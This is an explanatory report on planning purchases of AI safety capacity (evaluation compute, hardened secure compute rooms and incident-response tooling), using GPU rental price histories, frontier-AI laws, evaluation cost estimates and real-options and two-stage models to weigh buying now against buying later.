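# When to Buy AI Safety Capacity: Deciding What to Commit to Now and Later When Need and Prices Are Uncertain

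## What is being bought, and why the date matters

AI safety capacity is the staff, equipment and software that an organisation needs to test AI systems, protect them from theft and respond when they fail. AI developers, government institutes and independent testing firms buy it. It has three parts. Evaluation capacity is the staff, compute (computing power) and test suites needed to measure what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Secure compute means computing facilities that can keep a capable attacker from stealing or altering AI models. Incident-response tooling is the logs, procedures, software and on-call staff needed to detect, contain and report AI failures or misuse.

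A buyer of AI safety capacity has to decide how much to commit to now and how much to leave for later. A commitment is a payment or contract whose cost the buyer cannot fully recover if the need never appears. The buyer can't count on ordering everything on the day of need at today's price, because prices change and each kind of capacity has a lead time, the gap between ordering it and being able to use it, which can run from minutes to years. Meanwhile, the buyer learns how capable the next models are, what regulators demand, and which tests still work.

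No published model covers this whole decision for AI safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closest. It models how much of its compute an AI lab should devote to safety research instead of improving its models or serving customers, but it takes the lab's total compute as given. Economists and operations researchers have studied how much capacity to buy, and when, for factories and other equipment, and their models can be applied here with some care.

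### Testing a model: GPU-hours and staff

A team that has to test each new model before release needs people to design and run the tests, the tests themselves, and GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. In March 2026, the one-year contract price for Nvidia's H100 chip was $2.35 per GPU-hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). At that price, renting 64 GPUs for a year, for example, would cost about $1.3 million.

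GPU time is the easiest part to reuse. The same chips can train models or serve customers, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip market, heard of renters who subdivided their clusters and sublet the pieces. Lead time is normally short because cloud providers rent GPUs on demand, but it can lengthen without much warning. In early 2026, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

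A team that buys chips outright also bears their loss in value. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracks eBay prices for two older Nvidia chips. The V100 launched at $10,000 in 2018 and sold for about $60 in March 2026. The paper fits this decline with the curve P(t) = P₀ · exp(−(t/τ)^β), where P₀ is the launch price, τ sets the time scale in months and β sets the shape. For the V100, τ = 48.3 and β = 2.43. A β above 1 means that the chip loses a growing share of its remaining value each year. The curve gives about $3,700 after four years, $1,800 after five and $60 after nearly eight. The evidence for the newer A100 is less clear, because the paper gives its used price as $1,900 in one place and $5,800 in another, against $12,000 at launch.

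Old chips still work. Cao and colleagues served a 70-billion-parameter language model for a year on a cluster they built from 128 used V100s. But old chips become less economical, because they use far more electricity for each word of output than current ones. How fast this happens is disputed. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, argues that resale is weak because a buyer of used chips also needs power, cooling, networking and expertise, and the firms that have those are mostly the firms trying to sell. Fortune (2025) reported the opposite view from the research firm Alpine Macro, which said that better software can make a five-year-old A100 two to three times faster than it was at launch. Rental prices supported the more optimistic view for most of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October that even A100s cost more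 to rent than in January. A marketplace for used H100s and A100s also opened in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

For a safety team, the problem is probably timing. If AI development slows, the team needs less testing and wants to sell its chips at the same time as everybody else.

An organisation cannot resell its evaluation staff, but it can move them to other work, and people who know how to build one test can build the next. Test suites have almost no resale value and go out of date quickly. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, evaluators can no longer use the suite to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability or to distinguish it from a stronger successor. Questions also leak into training data, so a high score may reflect memorisation. A suite of short questions also reveals little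 about a system that works on its own for hours.

### Protecting a model: a hardened data-centre room

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft, is the most demanding public design for secure compute. Security Level 5 (SL5) means protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. Under the draft, the systems holding the model sit in a room whose walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding stops radio signals from escaping, separate power conditioning stops eavesdroppers from using the power line to monitor activity, and wireless devices are banned. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and two authorised staff must be present at all times.

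The draft borrows much of this from the American rules for a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room where US agencies and their contractors handle secret intelligence. SCIF prices therefore give a rough idea of the cost. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts large SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and small or complex ones at more than $1,000, so an illustrative 2,000-square-foot room would cost between $1 million and $2 million. A room full of AI chips would likely cost much more because it also needs heavy power and cooling.

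Lead time is the main difficulty. Government accreditation of a SCIF usually takes six to 18 months on top of planning and construction, according to Plante Moran. An AI company following the SL5 draft could avoid that wait, because the draft lets the company's own chief security officer accredit the room, but it would still have to build the room and wait for parts. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, reported that lead times for transformers, switchgear, cooling systems and generators were often more than a year. Security features inside the chips take even longer, since vendors need years to develop them. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a lab cannot add such things quickly once the need is urgent.

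A finished room has some value to others. Companies with classified contracts rent shared SCIFs, and a landlord may be glad to have one in the building. But the room may have negative resale value. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) advises landlords worried about damage to consider negotiating a duty to restore the space. The tenant would then pay both to build the room and to remove it.

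A secure room can become outdated suddenly when the rules change, even if nothing in it has worn out. In 2025 the US intelligence community rewrote its SCIF standard to require more shielding against radio and electromagnetic eavesdropping, built into the walls, ceilings and doors. Stolley and colleagues expect that many existing SCIFs, if not most, will need a complete rebuild to comply, and that retrofitting may cost more than starting again.

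### Responding to a failure: a log store and a team on call

The third purchase is a store of records (what users asked, what the model did, which staff changed its settings) and a team on call at night. Staffing is most of the cost. Filling one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness.

Little of this can be resold, but much of it can be reused. The storage is ordinary, and a company can rent it by the month. With training, an incident team that already handles hacking can also handle AI failures. US government guidance reproduced in the SL5 draft recommends the same approach for insider-threat programmes, which can use existing incident-handling teams. However, procedures become outdated when the systems they describe change, and a team that never practises gets slower.

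A company can rent log storage within a day, but it can't buy last month's records if nobody kept them.

Spending on response can be worthwhile even if it prevents no break-ins. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender that pays to raise its rates of discovery and repair, knowing that the attacker will adapt. In the model, for some cost levels, the best plan puts all the new money into repair, and the outcome can improve even though compromises are as frequent as before. It is less clear whether standard products can do this work in an AI data centre. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, monitoring that works in ordinary corporate IT may be infeasible at the data rates of AI systems, and isolating a machine always means losing compute time.

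### Four ways to lose

A buyer who commits early risks paying for capacity that sits idle. If the illustrative testing team uses its 64 GPUs for only 40% of the year, each GPU-hour it uses costs $5.88 instead of $2.35. The buyer pays on-call staff mostly for time when they are available but not working, so readiness is the sensible measure for them.

A buyer who waits risks paying more. The standard measure is the inflation factor, λ, which is the later price, discounted to today, divided by today's price. A one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 per hour in October 2025 and $2.35 five months later, so λ was about 1.35 at an illustrative interest rate of 5% a year. λ can also fall below 1. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reported that contract prices for the newer B300 and GB300 chips dropped 10% in November 2026, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling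 Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

The shortfall cost is the loss suffered when needed capacity cannot be had in time at any price. For a testing team, this might mean a delayed release or a release without tests. For secure compute, it might mean a stolen model. The winter of 2025–26 shows how this cost differs from a price rise. Suppose the team had known in October 2025 that it would need its GPUs from March 2026. A year's contract signed in October would have cost about $953,000 and given seven useful months, at $136,000 each. One signed in March would have cost $1.32 million and given twelve, at $110,000 each. Waiting would have been cheaper per useful month, even though prices rose nearly 40%. But by March, SemiAnalysis found, it was becoming close to impossible to rent an H100 for any term, so a team that waited might not have been able to get the GPUs at all.

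*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the same worry on a larger scale. It recommends that laboratories build evaluation infrastructure that grows with the capability of their models, but cautions that many such preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

Finally, an early buyer can buy the wrong thing because it does not yet know what it needs, as with the stale test suites and the obsolete SCIFs. American guidance on AI data-centre security was still a draft in August 2026. The law firm Wiley's alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that the draft leaves out the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, which a related initiative will address. These are some of the slowest things to change, and anyone who starts building now does so before the guidance on them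 exists.

### Comparing money across dates and outcomes

Weighing these costs takes four ideas from finance.

- Discounting converts a later payment into today's money. At 5% a year, $105 due in twelve months is worth $100 now.
- A nominal price is the figure on the invoice, and a real price strips out general inflation. If a room goes from $1 million to $1.06 million while prices overall rise 3%, its nominal price is up 6% and its real price about 2.9%. Market interest rates already include expected inflation, so they belong with nominal prices.
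- A sunk cost is money that no decision can bring back. A firm that has spent $800,000 on a half-built room, and can finish it for $400,000 or rent an equally good one for $300,000, should rent.
- Expected cost weights each possible cost by its probability. A 30% chance of having to pay $1 million has an expected cost of $300,000.

The date matters because signing creates a sunk cost. The buyer can choose how to use the whole sum until they sign, but only its resale or reuse value afterwards.

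### Two models for the decision

A two-stage stochastic model helps a planner decide how much to buy now. In the version described in the NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, the planner chooses some quantities today, a random event happens overnight, and the planner takes corrective action tomorrow. The best first purchase minimises expected cost over both days. Dantzig (1955), in *Linear Programming under Uncertainty*, and E. M. L. Beale independently founded this method in the same year.

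A real-options model helps with a different choice, whether to commit now or wait. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later, and the model calculates the value of keeping that right. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) derives a formula for that value and finds that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) develops the idea into a general theory of investments that a firm cannot undo.

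*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a real-options model of how companies adopt AI, repeats a caution from earlier management research that waiting counts as an option only if there is a credible right to invest later, a limit on the downside, and a real decision still to make. A team that put off renting GPUs in October 2025 may have thought it had a right to rent them later, but by March it had no way to do so.

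## Estimating how much capacity will be needed

Both models start from the same input, a short list of possible needs with a probability for each. A safety team rarely has such a list. It is more likely to know that the company plans more releases next year and that regulators will probably want more testing. To get from there to numbers, a planner can split the need into parts small enough to count. For evaluation capacity the split is

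need in GPU-hours = N × r × c

where N is the number of evaluations in the year, r is the number of runs in each evaluation and c is the GPU-hours per run. An evaluation here means one complete test of one version of a model for one kind of danger, such as skill at hacking. A run is one attempt at one task. If a suite has 200 tasks and the model attempts each of them five times, the evaluation has 1,000 runs, and at an illustrative 5 GPU-hours per run it uses 5,000 GPU-hours.

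The same kind of multiplication works for secure compute (the number of models that need protection times the chips each one occupies) and for incident response (the number of systems to watch times the records each one produces in a day). The worked example covers evaluation because the public evidence for it is much better.

### What sets off an evaluation

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The earliest is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the Illinois governor signed in July 2026, both take effect on 1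 January 2027.

All three laws require a developer to publish a report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable chance that the model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

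The laws leave the amount of testing to the developer. Each large company writes its own safety framework, which defines the model changes that count as substantial, and must then follow it. In New York, a company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Two companies with identical models can therefore be required to run different numbers of evaluations, so a planner should probably read the company's framework before the statutes.

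Large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. They don't have to run a new assessment each quarter.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), neither of the other two states requires this. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and does not have to re-run any tests, so the audits will mostly increase demand for auditors and record-keeping. They may also add some GPU-hours indirectly, because a published audit report could reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised.

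The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three statutes as sharing one core template. A model released nationwide in spring 2027 will fall under all three, but each law accepts a system card (the long report that many developers publish with a new model), so the developer can run its tests once and publish one document. The three laws therefore count as one trigger when estimating capacity.

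The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers bring in outside evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The EU also published a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Only signatories need to include this commitment when estimating how much capacity they will need.

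Voluntary promises are harder to convert into a number. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. It says companies should have internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees everyone else, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*), so the accord probably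 adds little to N for those two companies.

The US government also tests some models itself. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But nobody outside the scheme can work out how much testing it will require. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House would share its framework for vetting models before release only with a select group of companies.

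Congress is the largest unknown for 2027. Democrats take control in January, and groups such as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute want mandatory audits for every frontier developer, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects a push for legislation on frontier models but thinks divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

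A federal law might not increase the number of evaluations. One House bill from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, who is behind the bill with Representative Jay Obernolte, said in November that more protective state laws would stand. A federal trigger could therefore replace the state one or apply alongside it, and a planner who always adds the two together will overestimate the capacity needed.

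### How much computing one evaluation takes

The best public cost figures concern agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that compares agents on common tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models on nine benchmarks. That comes to $1.84 per run, or about $490 for one model on one benchmark. But one full pass through a benchmark cost between 12 cents and $2,829, depending on the test, the model, the software wrapped around the model and how much text it could process.

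These figures are mostly prices for access to other companies' models, so they convert only roughly into GPU-hours. At the March 2026 rental price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, $490 would pay for about 210 GPU-hours.

One run per task isn't enough, though, because agents' results vary from run to run. On one customer-service test, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. Hugging Face estimates that repeating every HAL run eight times would raise the bill to about $320,000, or roughly 1,700 GPU-hours per model and benchmark.

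Safety testers have another reason to repeat runs, since an attacker may need only one success. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of runs. In eight runs, the tester has a 34% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95⁸). Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs.

Some tests need a lot of compute because the agent has to train models itself. One pass through MLE-Bench, OpenAI's test built on 75 data-science competitions, takes 1,800 GPU-hours on the A10, a smaller chip than the H100. Three passes would take 5,400. By comparison, 5,000 GPU-hours is a lot for an evaluation but not unreasonable.

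Teams can shrink question-and-answer benchmarks much more than agent tests. Researchers found that they could cut the computing for one large question-and-answer suite by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, the best comparable saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5, from a method that keeps only tasks that past agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. Even that saving may be unavailable to a safety team, because the method preserves the ranking of models but drops the tasks that almost no model could do. Testers need those tasks to show whether a new model has a dangerous ability.

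Cutting the computing allowed per run has a similar problem. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how agents' success changes with their budget of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Agents needed millions of tokens for tasks that take a skilled human an hour, and billions for tasks that take a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In one simulated hacking exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model AISI tested could finish with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure and might have called the model safe.

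Larger budgets don't always raise scores. On a health benchmark, every model's score stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute is trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result for a given test, and to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. If that succeeds, c could fall a lot for some tests, but I would not plan on it yet.

The formula leaves out human baselines, the scores of skilled people on the same tasks, which evaluators use to interpret a model's score. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills from the evaluation nonprofit METR, uses 71 attempts by experts as its baseline. Baselines cost much more as tasks get longer. If two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, that is 3,200 hours of specialist work, or $960,000 at an illustrative $300 an hour, while 100,000 GPU-hours at $2.35 cost $235,000. A team pays for baselines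 once per test suite, so a planner should budget for them separately and not multiply them by N. Suites go out of date quickly, however, so the team will have to pay for new baselines when it replaces them.

### Three scenarios

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer expects to release or substantially modify five models in 2027 and tests each one for four kinds of danger, which makes 20 evaluations. If each evaluation takes 5,000 GPU-hours, the developer needs 100,000 GPU-hours.

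To get the other scenarios and their probabilities, the planner asks what could change this estimate, one question at a time. Will anyone impose stricter testing during the year? Congress could, as could New York's Department of Financial Services (which can write further reporting rules under the RAISE Act) or the company itself after a bad incident. The planner gives this a probability of 0.5. Stricter testing would mean testing for a fifth kind of danger and making eight attempts per task instead of five, which gives 25 evaluations of 8,000 GPU-hours each.

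If stricter testing does come, the planner estimates a 0.4 probability that it will also cover models the company uses only internally. This would add three models, for 40 evaluations in all. Internal models tend to be stronger, so testers would give them longer tasks, and the average run would rise from 5 GPU-hours to 6.25. Each evaluation would then take 10,000 GPU-hours.

| Scenario | Probability | Evaluations | GPU-hours each | Total GPU-hours |
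|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing stays as it is | 0.5 | 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Stricter testing of released models | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 25 | 8,000 | 200,000 |
| Stricter testing, internal models too | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 40 | 10,000 | 400,000 |

The mean is 0.5 × 100,000 + 0.3 × 200,000 + 0.2 × 400,000 = 190,000 GPU-hours.

The probabilities are judgements, and sensible people will disagree about them. Crowell & Moring's forecast contains no number that a planner could copy. A planner who puts the chance of stricter testing at 0.3 gets probabilities of 0.7, 0.18 and 0.12 and a mean of 154,000. Asking separate questions lets colleagues debate each answer and helps the planner see which news should change the estimate.

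### Where estimates go wrong

The best purchase may be above or below the mean, depending on how the loss from an idle hour compares with the loss from a late one. Planning for the mean is therefore a tempting mistake. A purchase of exactly 190,000 GPU-hours matches none of the scenarios. It has a 50% chance of being 90,000 hours too many, worth about $210,000 at $2.35 an hour, and a 20% chance of being 210,000 hours too few, in which case the team would have to buy the rest in whatever market exists by then.

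A subtler error is to treat several effects of one law as independent. In the example, the number of evaluations and the size of each rise together because the same rules drive both. Suppose a planner keeps the same probabilities but estimates the two separately. Multiplying the average number (25.5) by the average size (6,900 GPU-hours) gives a mean of about 176,000 GPU-hours, which is 14,000 too low. The error is much larger for the extreme case, where the chance of needing 400,000 GPU-hours falls from 20% to 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Counting the three state laws as separate sources of evaluations has the opposite effect and triples the estimated need.

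Extrapolating a single trend can mislead even when the trend is real. AISI had estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of hacking task that leading models can complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.7 months. When it raised the budget to 50 million tokens, the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper. Applied to the earlier estimate, that would shorten the doubling time to 2.9 months. Task length would then grow 17-fold in a year instead of 5.9-fold.

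The institute also found that the tokens an agent needs grow with task length raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. So if a team lengthens its hardest tasks as fast as models improve, each of those tasks could need 3.5 to 17 times as many tokens a year later. GPU-hours should grow more slowly, since newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens and newer chips process more tokens per hour. The illustrative scenarios assume that most tasks stay short, so they raise GPU-hours per run by at most a quarter. At 15 GPU-hours per run, the largest scenario would need 960,000 GPU-hours. A planner who expects long tasks to dominate should add a fourth scenario of about that size.

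Annual totals also don't show peaks in demand, which occur because evaluations cluster in short windows before releases. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model but got four (six calendar days). According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

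In the smallest scenario, 100,000 GPU-hours a year is an average of only 11 GPUs running around the clock. But the four evaluations of a single model take 20,000 GPU-hours, which requires 30 GPUs over four weeks or 139 over six days. The team from the earlier example, with 64 GPUs on a year's contract, has more than enough GPU-hours for the whole year's testing even in the largest scenario, but less than half the GPUs it needs to evaluate one model in six days.

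## Estimating whether prices will rise or fall

The scenarios give amounts of capacity. Turning them into money takes a price for each date on which the organisation might buy. If the price grows at a yearly rate g, the buyer discounts future money at a yearly rate r, and the purchase comes T years from now, then the inflation factor is

λ = ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^T

Suppose the price rises 20% in a year and the discount rate is 8%. Then λ = 1.20 / 1.08 = 1.11, so a buyer who waits pays $1.11 in today's money for what costs $1 now. If the buyer is certain to need the capacity, buying now is cheaper when λ is above 1, and waiting is cheaper when λ is below 1. If the need is uncertain, the threshold changes and can be calculated with the two-stage model.

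Buying early is cheaper only if the price grows faster than the discount rate. If the price grows 5% a year and the discount rate is 8%, the price is 16% higher after three years, but λ is only 0.92 because the buyer's money would have grown faster than the price.

The formula also assumes that the buyer can lock in today's price for capacity used later. Nobody can store a GPU-hour, so buying early means signing a rental contract that covers next year, or buying the chips.

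### GPU rents since 2024

GPU time has better price records than anything else a safety team buys. SemiAnalysis publishes a price history for the H100 alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. In that history, the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts was $2.80 per GPU-hour in early 2024, $1.95 in early 2025, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. A buyer who waited a year saved 30% if they started waiting in early 2024, but paid about 21% more if they started in early 2025.

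Until late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, most of the market expected H100 rents to drop considerably as cloud companies installed Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which computes more cheaply. Rents rose instead, and the rise from October to March compounds to 118% a year. Extending that trend would also have misled a planner. It would have put the rent at $3.70 by October 2026, but an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 that month, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index covers different rentals from the SemiAnalysis survey, so the comparison is rough.

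Several measures of GPU rental prices rose steeply during 2026, but by different amounts. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published rental data from Ornn, a company that tracks compute prices. Asianet Newsable reports rises since January of 160% for the H200 (an H100 with more memory), 120% for the Blackwell B200 and 35% for the H100. A Russian article on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143%, 111% and 54% respectively. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100 H100 and B200 rental prices rise* puts the B200's August rent only 10% to 20% above its January level.

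The two accounts of the Ornn data may be confusing price rises with another comparison. Andreessen Horowitz also measured how far rents stood above a schedule on which a chip loses value evenly over six years. Asianet reports a range of 9% to 143% for that gap, while the Russian article reports the same figures as price rises. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the schedule starts from January's price and falls, a rent that has risen 160% should be more than 160% above it. A planner who can't resolve the conflict should use both H100 figures, which put λ at about 1.27 or 1.45.

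Rents on the newest chips then fell. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese account of The Information's late-November report on unsold servers, describes the drop. An unnamed executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rates for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks. Eugene Cheah, who heads Featherless AI, had just agreed to three-to-five-year Blackwell leases at up to 20% below October's average. The hourly price of a B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants were sellers and 23% were buyers. The drop of about 10% that SemiAnalysis measured in November contracts is probably a better guide than the 40% figure, which made headlines but rests on one person's account.

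Part of the fall came from a change in the law. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese customers. Owners of thousands of B300s meant for that trade looked for other customers, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*, and one index of B300 rents fell from $7.72 an hour in late October to $7.19. Nobody could have predicted this effect by extending the price trend in October.

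There are also signs that chips are still scarce. New orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*. 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？* reports that TechCrunch found the main rental indexes had stayed fairly stable through the November scare, though most of the indexes' data comes from neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips).

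The size of the order may explain some of this. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out GPUs, said that prices were rising for large blocks with fast networks and falling for blocks below about 5,000 GPUs, according to IBTimes UK. A testing team that wants 64 GPUs, or 139 for a rushed evaluation, is well within the range where he said prices were falling.

A planner can sometimes skip the forecast, because a seller may quote a price today for later delivery. Sen reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX was offering H200s for early 2027 at around $5 an hour when Ornn's price for current deals was $6.53. That puts λ at about 0.75 for a buyer who can take the offer. But this is one seller's price, and SpaceX reportedly had about 50,000 H200s to rent out because Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease.

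At a discount rate of 8%, these movements give the following values of λ, each over the period shown and not per year.

| Chip and type of price | Period | λ |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | Early 2024 to early 2025 | 0.64 |
| H100, one-year contract | Early 2025 to March 2026 | 1.1 |
| H100, Ornn data | January to October 2026 | 1.27 or 1.45 |
| B300, hourly index | Late October to late November 2026 | 0.93 |
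| H200, SpaceX offer | November 2026 to early 2027 | 0.75 |

### Advertised prices and paid prices

The median advertised price for H100 rentals was $3.53, 29% higher than the $2.74 index of completed rentals in the same week. The two measures use different samples, and the index gives more weight to larger deals, while the median counts 36 listings from 34 providers equally.

SemiAnalysis gives a deeper reason for such gaps. Most GPU rentals run for six months or longer, at privately negotiated prices that never reach a public list. Providers leave their advertised on-demand prices unchanged for long periods, adjusting them when too many chips sit idle or none are left. In a shortage, the advertised price can therefore stay flat while nobody can rent at it.

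In early 2026, a planner could have concluded from public data that rents were rising, steady or falling. The one-year H100 contract price rose 32% between January and March. SemiAnalysis' composite index for the same chip stayed at about $2.80 even after on-demand H100s sold out, partly because the index gives the giant cloud companies extra weight and rejects implausible jumps. The Ornn data, according to the Russian account, showed H100 rents falling to about 23% below their January level at some point in the same quarter.

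Both prices in λ should therefore come from the same kind of source, for the same chip, contract length and order size. A planner who takes $2.74 as today's price and next year finds an advertised price of $3.53 would calculate λ as 1.19 even if no price had changed.

### The price of an input and the price of a result

The prices of inputs, such as GPU-hours, memory chips and specialists' time, can move in the opposite direction from the cost of a result, such as a finished evaluation, because that cost also depends on how much of each input is used. In November, Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. Over the same period, customers renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

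Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast results get cheaper. They combined models' benchmark scores and token counts with the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025, and fitted

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is the date and logit(score) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The coefficient β₂ is the change in cost over time for a fixed score. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a fixed score fell about 5-fold a year on a set of hard science questions and about 12-fold on competition mathematics. For software tasks the estimate was also about 5-fold, but with only 13 data points the authors couldn't rule out that there had been no fall.

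They attribute roughly a 3-fold yearly gain to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. The data ends before GPU rents rose sharply in 2026, so the gain from hardware may since have reversed.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available at the time rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even as token prices fall. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the best score costs 10 times more.

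A safety team mostly faces the rising cost, because it has to test the model its company is about to release and can't substitute a cheaper one of last year's quality. The falling cost helps with supporting work, such as using a small model to read transcripts and flag the odd ones. The figures are only a rough guide for a safety team, because they include the sellers' profit margins, which a developer testing its own model doesn't pay, and leave out the newer long agent tests.

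Putting these trends into λ would be a mistake for a team that buys GPU-hours. Suppose GPU rents rise by half in a year. An evaluation that needs a third as many GPU-hours as before would cost half as much, and one that needs three times as many would cost 4.5 times as much, but the price of a GPU-hour has risen by 50% in both cases. The change in hours belongs in the need estimate, as a lower or higher c, and a planner who also puts it in λ counts it twice. The price of a result belongs in λ only when the team buys results, for example from an outside evaluator who charges a fixed fee per model.

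### Memory, pay and buildings

Rising component costs can push up GPU rents months later. By early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations, which left fewer GPUs to rent.

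Prices for finished hardware kept rising. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell chip, had a list price of about $8,565 in March 2025 and $16,000 in August 2026, according to The New Indian Express. The research firm TrendForce expects memory supply to stay tight through 2027. Rising prices also affect incident response, because a log store needs drives, and the storage chips inside them have become more expensive too.

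Cloud companies pass these costs on slowly because they bought much of their hardware before the surge. CloudPe, an Indian provider that bought early, expects GPU rents in India to rise 15% to 20% over 12 to 18 months. Akash Network (2026) forecasts a 10% to 20% rise for newer chips in 2027. Both sell computing power, so they have a reason to encourage customers to sign soon.

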